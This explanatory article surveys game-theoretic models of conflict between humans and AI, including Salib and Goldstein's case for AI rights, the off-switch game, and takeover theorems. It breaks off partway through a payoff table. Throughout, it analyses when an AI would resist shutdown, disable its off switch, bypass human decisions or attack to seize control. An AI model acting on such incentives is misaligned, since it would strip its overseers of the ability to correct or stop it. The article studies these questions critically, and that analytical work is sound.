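# Models of conflict between humans and AI: what they predict and whether they can inform risk estimates

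## What do models of human-AI conflict represent, and how do they work?

Models of human-AI conflict are simplified mathematical or computer descriptions of situations where people and advanced AI systems have incompatible goals and can act against each other. Researchers use them to work out when the two sides would fight, when they would leave each other alone, and what would change the outcome. Most of the models come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Others come from the formal study of war between states, and a smaller group are computer simulations with many agents. The AI in these models is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users do not want, and is usually at least roughly as capable as a human.

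### What counts as conflict

In this literature, "conflict" covers far more than war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law-review article built around a two-player game, defines a human "attack" as anything people might do to keep an AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing theirs. Attacks therefore range from a company retraining a faulty model to one side permanently disempowering or destroying the other.

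Salib and Goldstein group all of this together because they expect mild moves to escalate. An AI that killed only the executive who tried to switch it off would face reprisals from many other people, so each side has reason to strike in a way that the other cannot recover from. A reader who doubts that mild moves would escalate could accept that companies will constantly retrain misaligned systems and still not expect a catastrophe. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes the same escalation as driven by fear. People who suspect that an AI has reasons to seize control may shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has a reason to put itself out of their reach. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a weaker notion of conflict. It defines "disagreement" as whatever would follow if the two sides stopped cooperating,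 which might only mean that people lose land, energy and materials to AI through competition, without a war.

No struggle for control between humans and AI has ever played out, so researchers have no past cases to count. They have to rely on arguments, and the verbal ones disagree. For example, some people held that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programmed in a drive to survive. Others replied that almost any goal supplies a reason, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled this dispute as a game between a human who can press an off switch and a robot that can disable it. They solved the game and varied its assumptions to see which ones the answer depended on. The main reason to model an event that has never happened is that a model makes an argument's premises explicit enough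 for other people to check, although it can't supply the missing observations.

### Players, moves and payoffs

A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for a player, judged by that player's own goals. A player can have payoffs without having feelings or consciousness. Mohseni, for example, infers the preferences of both humans and AI from what they reliably do.

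Two players, "humans" and "AI", each choose whether to attack or hold back without seeing the other's choice. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In each cell below, the first number is the humans' ranking and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Humans hold back** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If the AI attacks, the humans get 2 by attacking and 1 by holding back. If the AI holds back, the humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. Attacking is better for the humans in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the AI. So both attack and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, even though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

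Mutual attack is also the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual peace is not an equilibrium because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by attacking alone.

The result depends on the order of the four payoffs, and swapping just two of them can produce a different game. If each side prefers peace to a successful attack (swapping the 4 and the 3), the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each side does best to do whatever it expects the other to do. The name comes from hunters who can bring down a stag together but are tempted to chase a rabbit alone if they doubt their companions. If instead mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides (swapping the 2 and the 1), the game is chicken, named after two drivers who race towards each other, each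 hoping the other will swerve.

| Game | Attack alone | Both hold back | Both attack | Hold back, other attacks | Nash equilibria without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both attack |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both hold back, or both attack |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | One attacks and the other holds back |

Each game describes a different way for a war to start. In a prisoner's dilemma, the sides can understand each other perfectly and still fight. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, connects the stag hunt with fear, where a state that would prefer peace attacks because it thinks the other is about to. The usual example is the rush to mobilise in July and August 1914, though some historians hold that Germany had aggressive aims from the start. Chicken fits brinkmanship, in which each side takes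 a position it cannot retreat from and counts on the other to give way. British and French expeditions did this in the Ohio valley in the 1750s, and their governments ended up in a war that, according to one historian, neither had wanted.

Salib and Goldstein, whose own game is a prisoner's dilemma, point out that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact sizes. This is true of a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt the sizes also affect how confident a side must be in the other before it is worth holding back. Let *q* be the probability that the other side holds back. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average and attacking is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is above one half. If the payoff for attacking alone rises from 3 to 3.9, the order and the equilibria stay the same, but *q* must now be above about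 91%. The sizes can matter in chicken too. If nothing settles which side should yield, there is a further equilibrium in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, both attack at once a quarter of the time.

Researchers do not agree on which game describes humans and AI. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) presents the relationship as an assurance game. A verbal description of a danger seldom determines which game applies. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match entries in a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. Of 1,612 entries, 604 involved several actors whose choices affected one another, and these fitted an average of about three games each. The matching was deliberately generous, which inflates the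 average, and not all the entries were about humans against AI (one of the resulting scenarios is an arms race between two states). Still, the result suggests that choosing a game means making a large assumption about the world.

### Games that last

The games above happen once. To handle a longer relationship, modellers add a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one period later. A payoff of 1 in every period forever is worth 10 today with a discount factor of 0.9, and 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

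Repetition can make peace stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two sides meet in every period and a single attack ends all trust, so both attack from then on. With the payoffs in the first table, a side that breaks the peace gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in each later period (2 instead of 3). If its discount factor is above one half, the later losses outweigh the gain, so it does better to keep the peace.

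But this works only if the victim survives to retaliate. If an attack permanently removes the other side, the winner might collect 4 instead of 3 in every period, and the more it cares about the future, the more it gains by attacking. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) studies an AI that can permanently end the risk of shutdown by taking over, and a far-sighted AI has a stronger motive to do so than a short-sighted one.

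### Agent-based models

A two-player game treats all of humanity as one decision-maker and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein borrow this simplification from models of war between states but acknowledge that there are many humans and may be many AIs. An agent-based model avoids the simplification by using a computer to simulate many individual agents that follow stated rules, and the overall outcome emerges from their interaction.

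The agents can differ from one another, and the modeller sets their rules but not the outcome. *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such simulations, mentions an artificial stock market whose traders had limited money and made random choices. Nobody had programmed in the patterns of real markets, but the simulated prices reproduced some of them. For example, turbulent days came in clusters, and extreme movements were more common than a bell curve would allow.

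In an invented example of how the method would apply to conflict with AI, a program simulates a few hundred human overseers and a few thousand AI agents. In each period, every overseer shuts down any AI agent that has refused an instruction, and every surviving AI agent becomes a little more likely to refuse for each shutdown it has witnessed. The program draws random numbers to decide who works with whom and who refuses, then updates everyone. One run may have little conflict, while in another, refusals and shutdowns may reinforce each other until they spread everywhere. The modeller therefore runs the program many times with new random draws and reports how the runs ended, for example that 120 of 1,000 ended in general conflict.

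So the output is a distribution of outcomes, whereas a game would yield an equilibrium. The 12% in this example is a frequency within the program. It depends on the rule that links witnessed shutdowns to refusals, and a steeper rule could give a very different figure.

Some researchers now use language models instead of written rules to control simulated agents. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) does this in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic grid world where agents move around in search of food. Such agents can respond to situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but nobody has written down the rules they follow. Lin and colleagues also note that ordinary statistical measures are often a poor guide to the quality of these simulations.

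### What a result can support

The least demanding use of a model is to show that a mechanism is possible. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch unless the human always decides perfectly, even if the robot has no malice or built-in drive to survive. One coherent example like this is enough to refute the claim that resistance requires such a drive, without measured payoffs.

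Salib and Goldstein use their game to compare policies. They solve it under several legal regimes, including present law, which treats an AI as its maker's property, and an alternative in which AI systems can own property and make contracts. The payoffs in such a comparison need not be exact, but the policies' ranking has to hold across the range of payoffs that a reasonable person might defend. Otherwise, the comparison only reflects the modeller's choice of numbers.

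Estimating a probability is the most demanding use, because most results about human-AI conflict are conditional. Saklakov's central theorem is that if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, no stable peace exists, because either the AI strikes or the humans foresee the threat and shut it down. The theorem can be correct even if nobody ever builds such an AI, so a forecast also needs the probability that the condition holds. Two analysts could agree that a prisoner's dilemma leads to war and that a stag hunt with enough trust leads to peace. If one gives the prisoner's dilemma a 60% chance and the other gives it 10%, and both otherwise expect the stag hunt, they will put the chance of war at 60% and 10%. The whole difference comes from judgements made outside the games.

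Saklakov concludes in the abstract that, without strong alignment or institutional measures, a capable and far-sighted AI "will default to a confrontational strategy". That reads like a prediction, but it comes from a model in which every takeover attempt is assumed to succeed. Mohseni labels the parts of the argument more carefully. Mohseni assumes that humans lose their leverage as AI grows more capable, defends that assumption in prose, and then proves theorems about what follows once the leverage is gone.

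Sensitivity analysis and validation help show how far to trust a model. Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see which changes alter its result, as with the change from 3 to 3.9 in the stag hunt. Validation means checking the model's inputs, mechanisms or outputs against evidence that its builders did not use. An epidemic model's outputs can be checked against new case counts as they arrive. A model of a war between humans and AI has no real outcomes to be compared with, so only its inputs and mechanisms can be checked.

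### How the field developed

Models of human-AI conflict use tools that are much older than the subject. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treated conflicts as bargaining problems in which the sides have both common and opposing interests. According to Baliga and Sjöström, James Fearon and Robert Powell did much to advance the formal theory in the 1990s and 2000s by modeling war as a costly lottery and trying to explain why the sides do not settle.

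Explicit games between humans and AI came later. The off-switch game was an early one, but its robot has no rival goal. It is designed to satisfy the human's preferences, which it is uncertain about. This may be why Salib and Goldstein describe their model as, to their knowledge, the first formal model of *competition* between humans and human-level AI. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied the bargaining model of war to AI with broadly human capabilities, and several more formal treatments followed in 2026. Agent-based modelling has also grown quickly. Lin and colleagues collected 97 works on how researchers interact with such simulations. The earliest notable one dates from 1996, and 73% appeared from 2023 onwards, although the search concentrated on 2023 and 2024.

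Mohseni observes that earlier bargaining work mostly compared peace with war, and instead compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and a sufficiently powerful AI could reduce that amount for humans to less than they have now. Both sides could then accept and keep to a settlement that left humans worse off than if they had never built the AI.

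## Does a simple two-player game predict that humans and AI will attack each other?

Salib and Goldstein's game predicts that humans and AI systems of roughly human ability will attack each other under today's law, because each side does best by attacking no matter what the other does. They argue that changing the law to let AI systems own property and make contracts would give both sides a reason not to attack. Both conclusions depend on payoffs they chose for illustration, and simple algebra shows how far those payoffs can move before the conclusions change.

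### The game under present law

Under present law, the owner of an AI system may copy, alter or delete it, and courts and police will back the owner against anyone who interferes. Salib and Goldstein call this the "state of nature" because the AI has no legal protection, and they derive both sides' motives from it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and to disable the police and other parts of government that would take the company's side.

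Each side can attack the other or "ignore" it, which means leaving it alone and pursuing its own goals. As before, each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both players attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give them 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein wrote in the abstract of an earlier draft that humans and AI "will be trapped" in this dilemma by default. They changed this to "will likely be trapped" in the published abstract.

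Salib and Goldstein apply the game only to moderately powerful AI, meaning systems of roughly human ability, give or take a wide margin, that might win or lose a fight with humanity. People can switch off weaker systems, including today's in their view, however much those systems' goals conflict with ours. A more powerful system could reliably overpower humanity, so it would have little to fear from people and perhaps nothing to gain from them. Even a system somewhat less clever than a person could be dangerous, because it can copy itself and work around the clock. Salib and Goldstein expect moderately powerful systems to be the norm in the short and medium term. The game deserves less weight if AI is likely to pass through this range in a few months.

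### What the payoffs assume

The numbers rest on four assumptions. First, a successful attacker gains because it can use resources that the other side would have consumed. Second, attacks also have drawbacks, including the use of weapons, collateral damage and the risk of defeat. Third, attacking is better than only defending against an attack. Finally, two simultaneous attacks destroy more than one does. In the table, the world is worth 6,000 in peace, 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a mutual one.

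These four assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma only with a fifth, that a one-sided attack destroys less than half of what there is to fight over. Salib and Goldstein assume that it destroys 1,000 of the 6,000, which leaves the winner with 5,000. If it destroyed 3,500, the winner would have 2,500, less than the 3,000 it would have had in peace. The first four assumptions would still hold, but the game would be a stag hunt, in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein have no data from which to estimate how much an attack would destroy.

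The prediction also depends on the third assumption. If a side under attack would lose less by giving in than by fighting back, the game is chicken, and one side attacks while the other yields.

The authors acknowledge that some of their results depend on the payoffs and that the state of nature could be a stag hunt or chicken. They prefer the prisoner's dilemma for two reasons. It fits many situations in which nobody enforces the rules, including conflicts between people. It is also the hardest of the three games to escape, so it calls for an unusually strong remedy. The second is a good reason to test a remedy on the prisoner's dilemma. A remedy that makes peace worth more than a successful attack would also work in chicken, where it would make peace the best choice whatever the other side did. But the difficulty of escape is not evidence that humans and AI are in a prisoner's dilemma.

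### A right not to be deleted

Salib and Goldstein argue that a law punishing AI systems for harming people would not deter a misaligned AI. In the state of nature, such an AI already expects its owner to delete or retrain it, so it has nothing more to lose from a further penalty.

They next consider giving the AI a right not to be needlessly switched off, deleted or given new goals. Its owner could still make it work all day on the owner's projects. The humans' hostile move is now to "exploit" the AI instead of destroying it, and the AI can attack or obey.

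| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The right moves 1,500 from humans to the AI in the top-right cell of the first table. Humans still do better by exploiting, whatever the AI does. An AI that expects exploitation gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for humans to exploit and the AI to obey, and both sides do better in it than if they attacked each other.

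This peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, the AI's best reply would be to attack, for a payoff of 5,000.

The peace is also fragile, because it depends on the size of the payoffs. The transfer has to exceed 1,000, or the AI will prefer to attack. It also has to leave humans with more than 3,000, or they'll prefer to leave the AI alone. With 5,000 to divide, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both conditions. Salib and Goldstein then lower the payoff for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 3,999. The state of nature is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a transfer of more than 1,000 now leaves humans with less than 2,999, so no version of the right can keep the peace.

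The paper describes this as a slight change in the assumptions, but it cuts the prize by a fifth. At 4,500, transfers between 1,000 and 1,500 would still work. The right can keep the peace only if the one-sided prize is larger than the sum of the payoffs from peace and from mutual attack, here 4,000. It therefore works when aggression is very lucrative and fails when it is only moderately so, because humans must gain enough from exploitation to share some of it and still prefer exploiting. The paper's point about the first game, that the exact numbers do not matter, no longer applies, because the policy works at 5,000 but fails at 3,999 even though the order of the payoffs is the same.

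Their second objection would apply even at 5,000. Everything the right gives the AI is taken from humans, so the AI has reason to expect them to repeal it. A footnote suggests modelling this as a series of rounds with the right in force, followed by a last round in the state of nature. Both sides would attack in the last round, and since each can foresee this, each has a reason to attack earlier. The danger is greater if AI is gaining strength, because humans may prefer to fight while they are still stronger.

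### Contracts and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein's preferred remedy is to give AI the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Courts could then enforce small exchanges. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. A contract between humans and AI not to destroy each other would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to sue.

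Without a contract, an exchange between a buyer and a seller is a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, each gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps it, the one who cheats gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A contract changes these payoffs because the victim can sue. After damages and legal costs, the cheater and the victim get 2 each, so each side does better by keeping the deal, whether or not the other does.

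Trade yields a payoff of 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but only trade can be repeated. The authors therefore combine the two games into one where each side can trade or attack in every round, and an attack ends play for good. After 1,667 rounds, trade has yielded 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
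| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to keep trading if the other trades, and to attack if the other attacks. This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also cites evidence that trade makes war between human groups less likely.

The other rights in the package protect the gains from trade. Without property rights, an owner could seize whatever an AI earned. Without the right to sue for harm, people could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted their terms. These rights also make punishment effective, because an AI with property and contracts has something to lose. The authors would withhold other rights. An AI free to improve or copy itself could quickly upset the balance of power, and one with full privacy could hide its capabilities, which would make it harder for the two sides to agree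 on who would win a fight.

### How long the two sides must expect to trade

The figure of 1,667 rounds is calculated with future payoffs weighted the same as present ones. Salib and Goldstein mention this in a footnote and say that discounting would generally only increase the number of rounds required. That is true only for very patient players, because for others no number of rounds is enough. If *d* is the discount factor, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994.

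With a discount factor of 0.9995, the footnote is right, and trade overtakes attack after about 3,580 rounds instead of 1,667. With 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, and with 0.99 it is worth 300. In both cases, no number of rounds is enough for trade to overtake attack, and each side still does better by attacking, whatever the other does. With 0.99, trade is worth even less to each side than the 1,000 it would get from mutual attack.

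How demanding this requirement is depends on how often the two sides trade. If a round lasts a day, a factor of 0.9994 means giving a payoff one year away about 80% of the weight of a payoff today, so even fairly impatient players would meet it. If a round lasts a year, the players have to discount the future by less than 0.06% annually, which almost nobody does. In the paper's scenario, humans and AI make billions of agreements, so frequent trade would suit its argument. But the paper does not specify what a payoff of 3 represents or how long a round lasts. The result depends mainly on how many years of trading profits a successful attack would be worth, which is about four and a half years with one trade a day and 1,667 years with one trade a year.

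The discount factor can also represent the chance that trade will end for some other reason, such as the repeal of AI rights or a company's decision to retire the system. If the players trade once a day, a player who doesn't otherwise discount the future does better to attack only if that chance is more than about 20% a year.

The comparison also assumes that the prize for attacking is 5,000 however patient the winner is, while the total value of trade grows with patience because trade yields a payoff in every round. But a winner might use the captured resources to produce something in every round too. If it gained more than 3 a round this way, greater patience would make attacking more attractive. The argument therefore requires AI systems to be less productive without humans than with them. Salib and Goldstein defend this using comparative advantage, the principle that a more capable party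 can still gain by leaving some tasks to a less capable one.

### How much trust trade requires

A stag hunt has two equilibria, and even very patient players may end up in the one where both attack. Suppose lasting trade is worth *X* to each side, and a side thinks the other will trade with probability *q*. Trading is then worth *qX* on average, because a side that trades with an attacker gets nothing. Attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Trading is better only if *q* is above 1,000/(*X* − 4,000).

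| Value of lasting trade to each side | Rounds needed without discounting | Discount factor needed if trade never ends | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 0.9994 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 0.9995 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3,334 | 0.9997 | 17% |
| 24,000 | 8,000 | 0.9999 | 5% |

When trade is only just worth more than attack, a side should still attack if it sees even a 1% chance that the other will. That threshold rises quickly as trade becomes more valuable. If trade is worth 10,000, a side does better by trading even if it thinks the other will probably attack.

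Salib and Goldstein use two standard concepts to choose between the two equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives both players more, which here is always trade. The risk-dominant equilibrium, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two moves, it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Salib and Goldstein say that trade meets both definitions because its payoffs are far higher than those of conflict. This holds when lasting trade is worth more than 6,000, but between 5,000 and 6,000, which their solved table also allows, attack is risk-dominant. They add that if the payoffs are closer together, or if either side doubts the other's rationality, the players will need something else to coordinate on, and they think the law could serve.

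The claim about risk dominance seems to fail in a smaller, three-round example in the article's appendix. A side that attacks alone gets 10, and the side it attacks gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 2, and if they trade for all three rounds, each gets 12. The article calls trade the unique risk-dominant equilibrium of the first round. But a player who thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack gets an average of 6 from either choice, so the two equilibria tie on risk dominance.

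The example includes a third move, breaking a contract without attacking. In the table as printed, this move does not break the tie, since a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to make any of the three moves still gets the same average from trading as from attacking. However, the table seems to have two entries swapped, because it gives 11 to a side that cheats in the first round and 10 to its victim, while the rules in the text imply the opposite. With these corrected, trade has a slightly higher average than attack, though the two still tie when compared directly. These details would matter little if trade were worth 20 instead of 12, but an example meant to prove the general result should not depend on a tie.

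### Why the last round matters

A more serious problem arises when a player trades for a while and then attacks. Salib and Goldstein write that if a player attacks at any point, the players' total payoffs are the ones in the matrix. Under this rule, an AI that had earned 3,000 from trade and then attacked would lose that 3,000 and finish with 5,000.

The appendix must be using the same rule, because it treats a total of 12 each as an equilibrium in the third and last round, when each side has already earned 8 from the first two. The totals under the two possible rules are as follows.

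| Last-round choices | Total if war wipes out earlier gains | Total if each side keeps earlier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Attack while the other trades | 10 | 18 |
| Both trade | 12 | 12 |
| Both attack | 2 | 10 |
| Trade while the other attacks | 0 | 8 |

If war wipes out earlier gains, a side that expects the other to trade does best to trade too. But if each side keeps what it has earned, the last round is a prisoner's dilemma and both attack. In the second round, a side that has already earned 4 then finishes with 14 if it attacks a trading partner and 10 if it trades, because the mutual attack in the last round adds only 2. Both sides therefore attack in the second round and, by the same reasoning, in the first, so no trade takes place.

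An attacker would probably keep some of its earlier gains. A war could destroy savings and machines, but people would still benefit from vaccines they had already received. Salib and Goldstein themselves imagine an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers, and any it had found before a war would still count towards that goal afterwards.

In another footnote, they say that the peaceful equilibrium "only emerges if the game is modeled as indefinite", that is, with no fixed number of rounds. This is correct if players keep their gains, but it conflicts with the appendix, where players keep trading in a game of exactly three rounds only because late attackers lose what they earned.

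The version with no fixed end is more convincing, and peace is possible in it even if players keep their gains. If they do keep them, past trade is irrelevant to the decision, because in every round each side compares the trade it still expects with the 5,000 it could take now. Two sides that had traded peacefully for 10,000 rounds would be no safer than two that had just begun, unless the experience had made them trust each other more. Peace would still require each side to expect about 1,667 further rounds on average. If both knew of a date after which humans would have nothing left to sell, the last-round reasoning would apply, and peace could collapse well before that date. Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy fails if human labour loses its value to AI and no resources worth exchanging remain.

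### Whether an AI would believe in its rights

Humans could repeal AIs' contract rights just as they could repeal a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would then lose the gains from trade. They point out that governments seldom tax foreign companies or resident non-citizens so heavily that their property rights become worthless, although foreign companies cannot vote and non-citizens are barred from many elections. Such taxes would destroy the benefits of dealing with them.

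This is a reasonable answer to the threat of all-out attack, but the game leaves out a more likely move, confiscating an AI's property without destroying the AI. Suppose endless trade is worth 6,000 to humans and an AI saves everything it earns. After 2,000 rounds, its savings are also worth 6,000. After that, humans would gain more by seizing the savings than by continuing to trade, provided the savings were worth as much to humans as to the AI and the AI could not fight back. An AI that spent its income as it earned it would be a less tempting target. The comparison with foreign companies supports the paper's argument here, since states mostly leave foreign wealth alone, but those companies often have a home government to complain on their behalf.

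Salib and Goldstein also reject the view that legal rights do not matter because both sides will simply follow their interests. They argue that judges will not enforce an AI's contracts against the written rules, and that companies will not give bank accounts to obsolete models unless they have to. Even if the payoffs already favour lasting trade, they think the law is useful as a signal. The two sides would then be in a stag hunt, and humans could show AI systems which equilibrium they intend to play by granting them rights.

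This is their main argument for granting rights early, before AI is strong enough to be a threat. People could dominate a weak AI and keep all the value of its work, so trading with it instead would be a sacrifice, which would make their intentions more believable than a promise would. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the sacrifice has to raise an AI's confidence in humans above 50%. If it is worth only a little more than 5,000, almost no sacrifice would be enough.

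One objection to granting AI systems rights early is that the rights could prove impossible to withdraw. The paper argues that this is unlikely, because if some AI systems tried to seize power and failed, people would unite against sharing the world with them and would override the rights. But the easier the rights are to override, the less they reassure an AI. Revocable rights could still reassure an AI that intends to trade if people revoked them only after an attack, since it would have no reason to fear that rule. However, it would still have to trust frightened people to distinguish it from the systems that attacked.

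### Other payoffs and other players

The state of nature gives both sides the same payoffs, but in reality one might depend on the other much more. Suppose humans rely on AI to run power grids and supply chains, so that destroying it would leave them with 2,500 instead of 5,000, while the AI would still get 5,000 from a successful attack. Humans would now prefer peace, which gives them 3,000. But the AI would still do better by attacking whatever humans did, and humans who understood this would attack too, since that would leave them with 1,000 instead of nothing. War therefore results even if only one side, whether humans or the AI, would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

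If both sides depend on each other, and each would get only 2,500 from a one-sided attack, the game is a stag hunt even if no one has granted any rights. But each side would have to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If mutual dependence also raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 4,000, 40% confidence would be enough. This is some reason to expect that close economic ties would help even without new laws, provided that both sides depend on them.

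The prediction also depends on who the human player is. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI company enjoys most of the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, while the danger of retaliation falls on everyone. But their game treats the company and the rest of humanity as one player. Suppose that humanity as a whole values peace at 3,000 and a one-sided attack on the AI at 2,500, but that the company would gain 3,500 from the attack because its customers bear the losses. If the company decides, it attacks regardless of what the AI does, and the AI's best reply is to attack as well. Humanity could therefore be drawn into a war that it would have avoided by deciding collectively. A rule that made companies pay for the risks of a shutdown might prevent this without giving AI any rights.

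All of these games, including the stag hunt that follows from trade, also keep the payoffs fixed while AI becomes more capable. When lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI needs to be 50% confident that humans won't attack before it will choose peace. If the AI grows stronger, so that it would get 3,000 from mutual attack instead of 1,000, it needs 75% confidence. If a one-sided attack becomes worth more than 6,000 to it, it will attack however confident it is, and the game again predicts certain war. Humans who see this coming have a reason to strike while the AI is still weak, and an AI that expects them to do so has less reason to trust them now. Salib and Goldstein claim that trade avoids this problem because it benefits both sides. That is true in their model only because the gain from each trade and the payoff from attacking never change.

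## When would an AI that can be shut down gain by seizing control?

In Salib and Goldstein's game, much of the AI's reason to attack comes from the threat of deletion or retraining. Models that examine this threat on its own suggest that an AI with its own goals would gain by seizing control if it expected to lose more from shutdown than from the takeover. An AI that tries to serve people but is unsure what they want may do better to leave its off switch alone. Whether an AI would gain depends heavily on what it believes about the people who control the switch: whether they press it for good reasons, how often they press it, and whether the AI's own behaviour affects their decision.

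### Why an uncertain AI might leave the switch alone

In the off-switch game, a robot does not know how much an action is worth to a human. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot and the human both receive the value of the action if it goes ahead and 0 if it does not.

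Suppose the human knows the action's value and always decides correctly. Waiting is then never worse than acting, because it gives the same result if the action is good and 0 instead of a loss if the action is bad. By similar reasoning, waiting is never worse than switching off. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant thinks that an expensive hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, the user agrees 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the robot is 90% sure the user wants the hotel, and it still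 gains slightly by asking, which is worth 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

Waiting benefits the robot because the human's decision depends on how good the action is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this by replacing the human with a chance event, such as a lightning strike, that stops the robot with a fixed probability however good the action is. The value of waiting is then an average of the values of acting and switching off, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

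### When uncertainty is not enough

A robot designed to help people has to allow for their mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot's incentive to let a human decide whether to switch it off grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the human's judgement gets worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when human judgement is imperfect, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what the human wants.

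*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of human error. In this model, the robot's choice depends on five quantities: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Compared with acting at once, waiting for the human's decision loses value when the human blocks a good action and gains value when the human blocks a bad one. The robot bypasses the human if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain.

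In the first hotel example, this happens if the user gives the wrong answer more than about 31% of the time. In the second, where the robot is more confident, an error rate of about 1.2% is enough, as Neth also calculates. For any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will ignore the human.

This weakens one of the main attractions of the off-switch game, that designers would not have to specify human preferences exactly. Neth argues that they would instead have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is probably just as hard. Designers could make the robot very unsure of everything, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful.

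An AI that wants to learn what people prefer might still not defer to them. Suppose the user in the second hotel example answers wrongly 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking without asking. The robot loses nothing by listening to the answer, but it will book the hotel whatever the user says. Neth adds that an AI can have a reason to refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with sources of information other than the human's decision might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

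Private information creates a different problem, even if the human never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both players:

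| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version running** | 3 | −5 |
| **New version running** | −1 | 5 |

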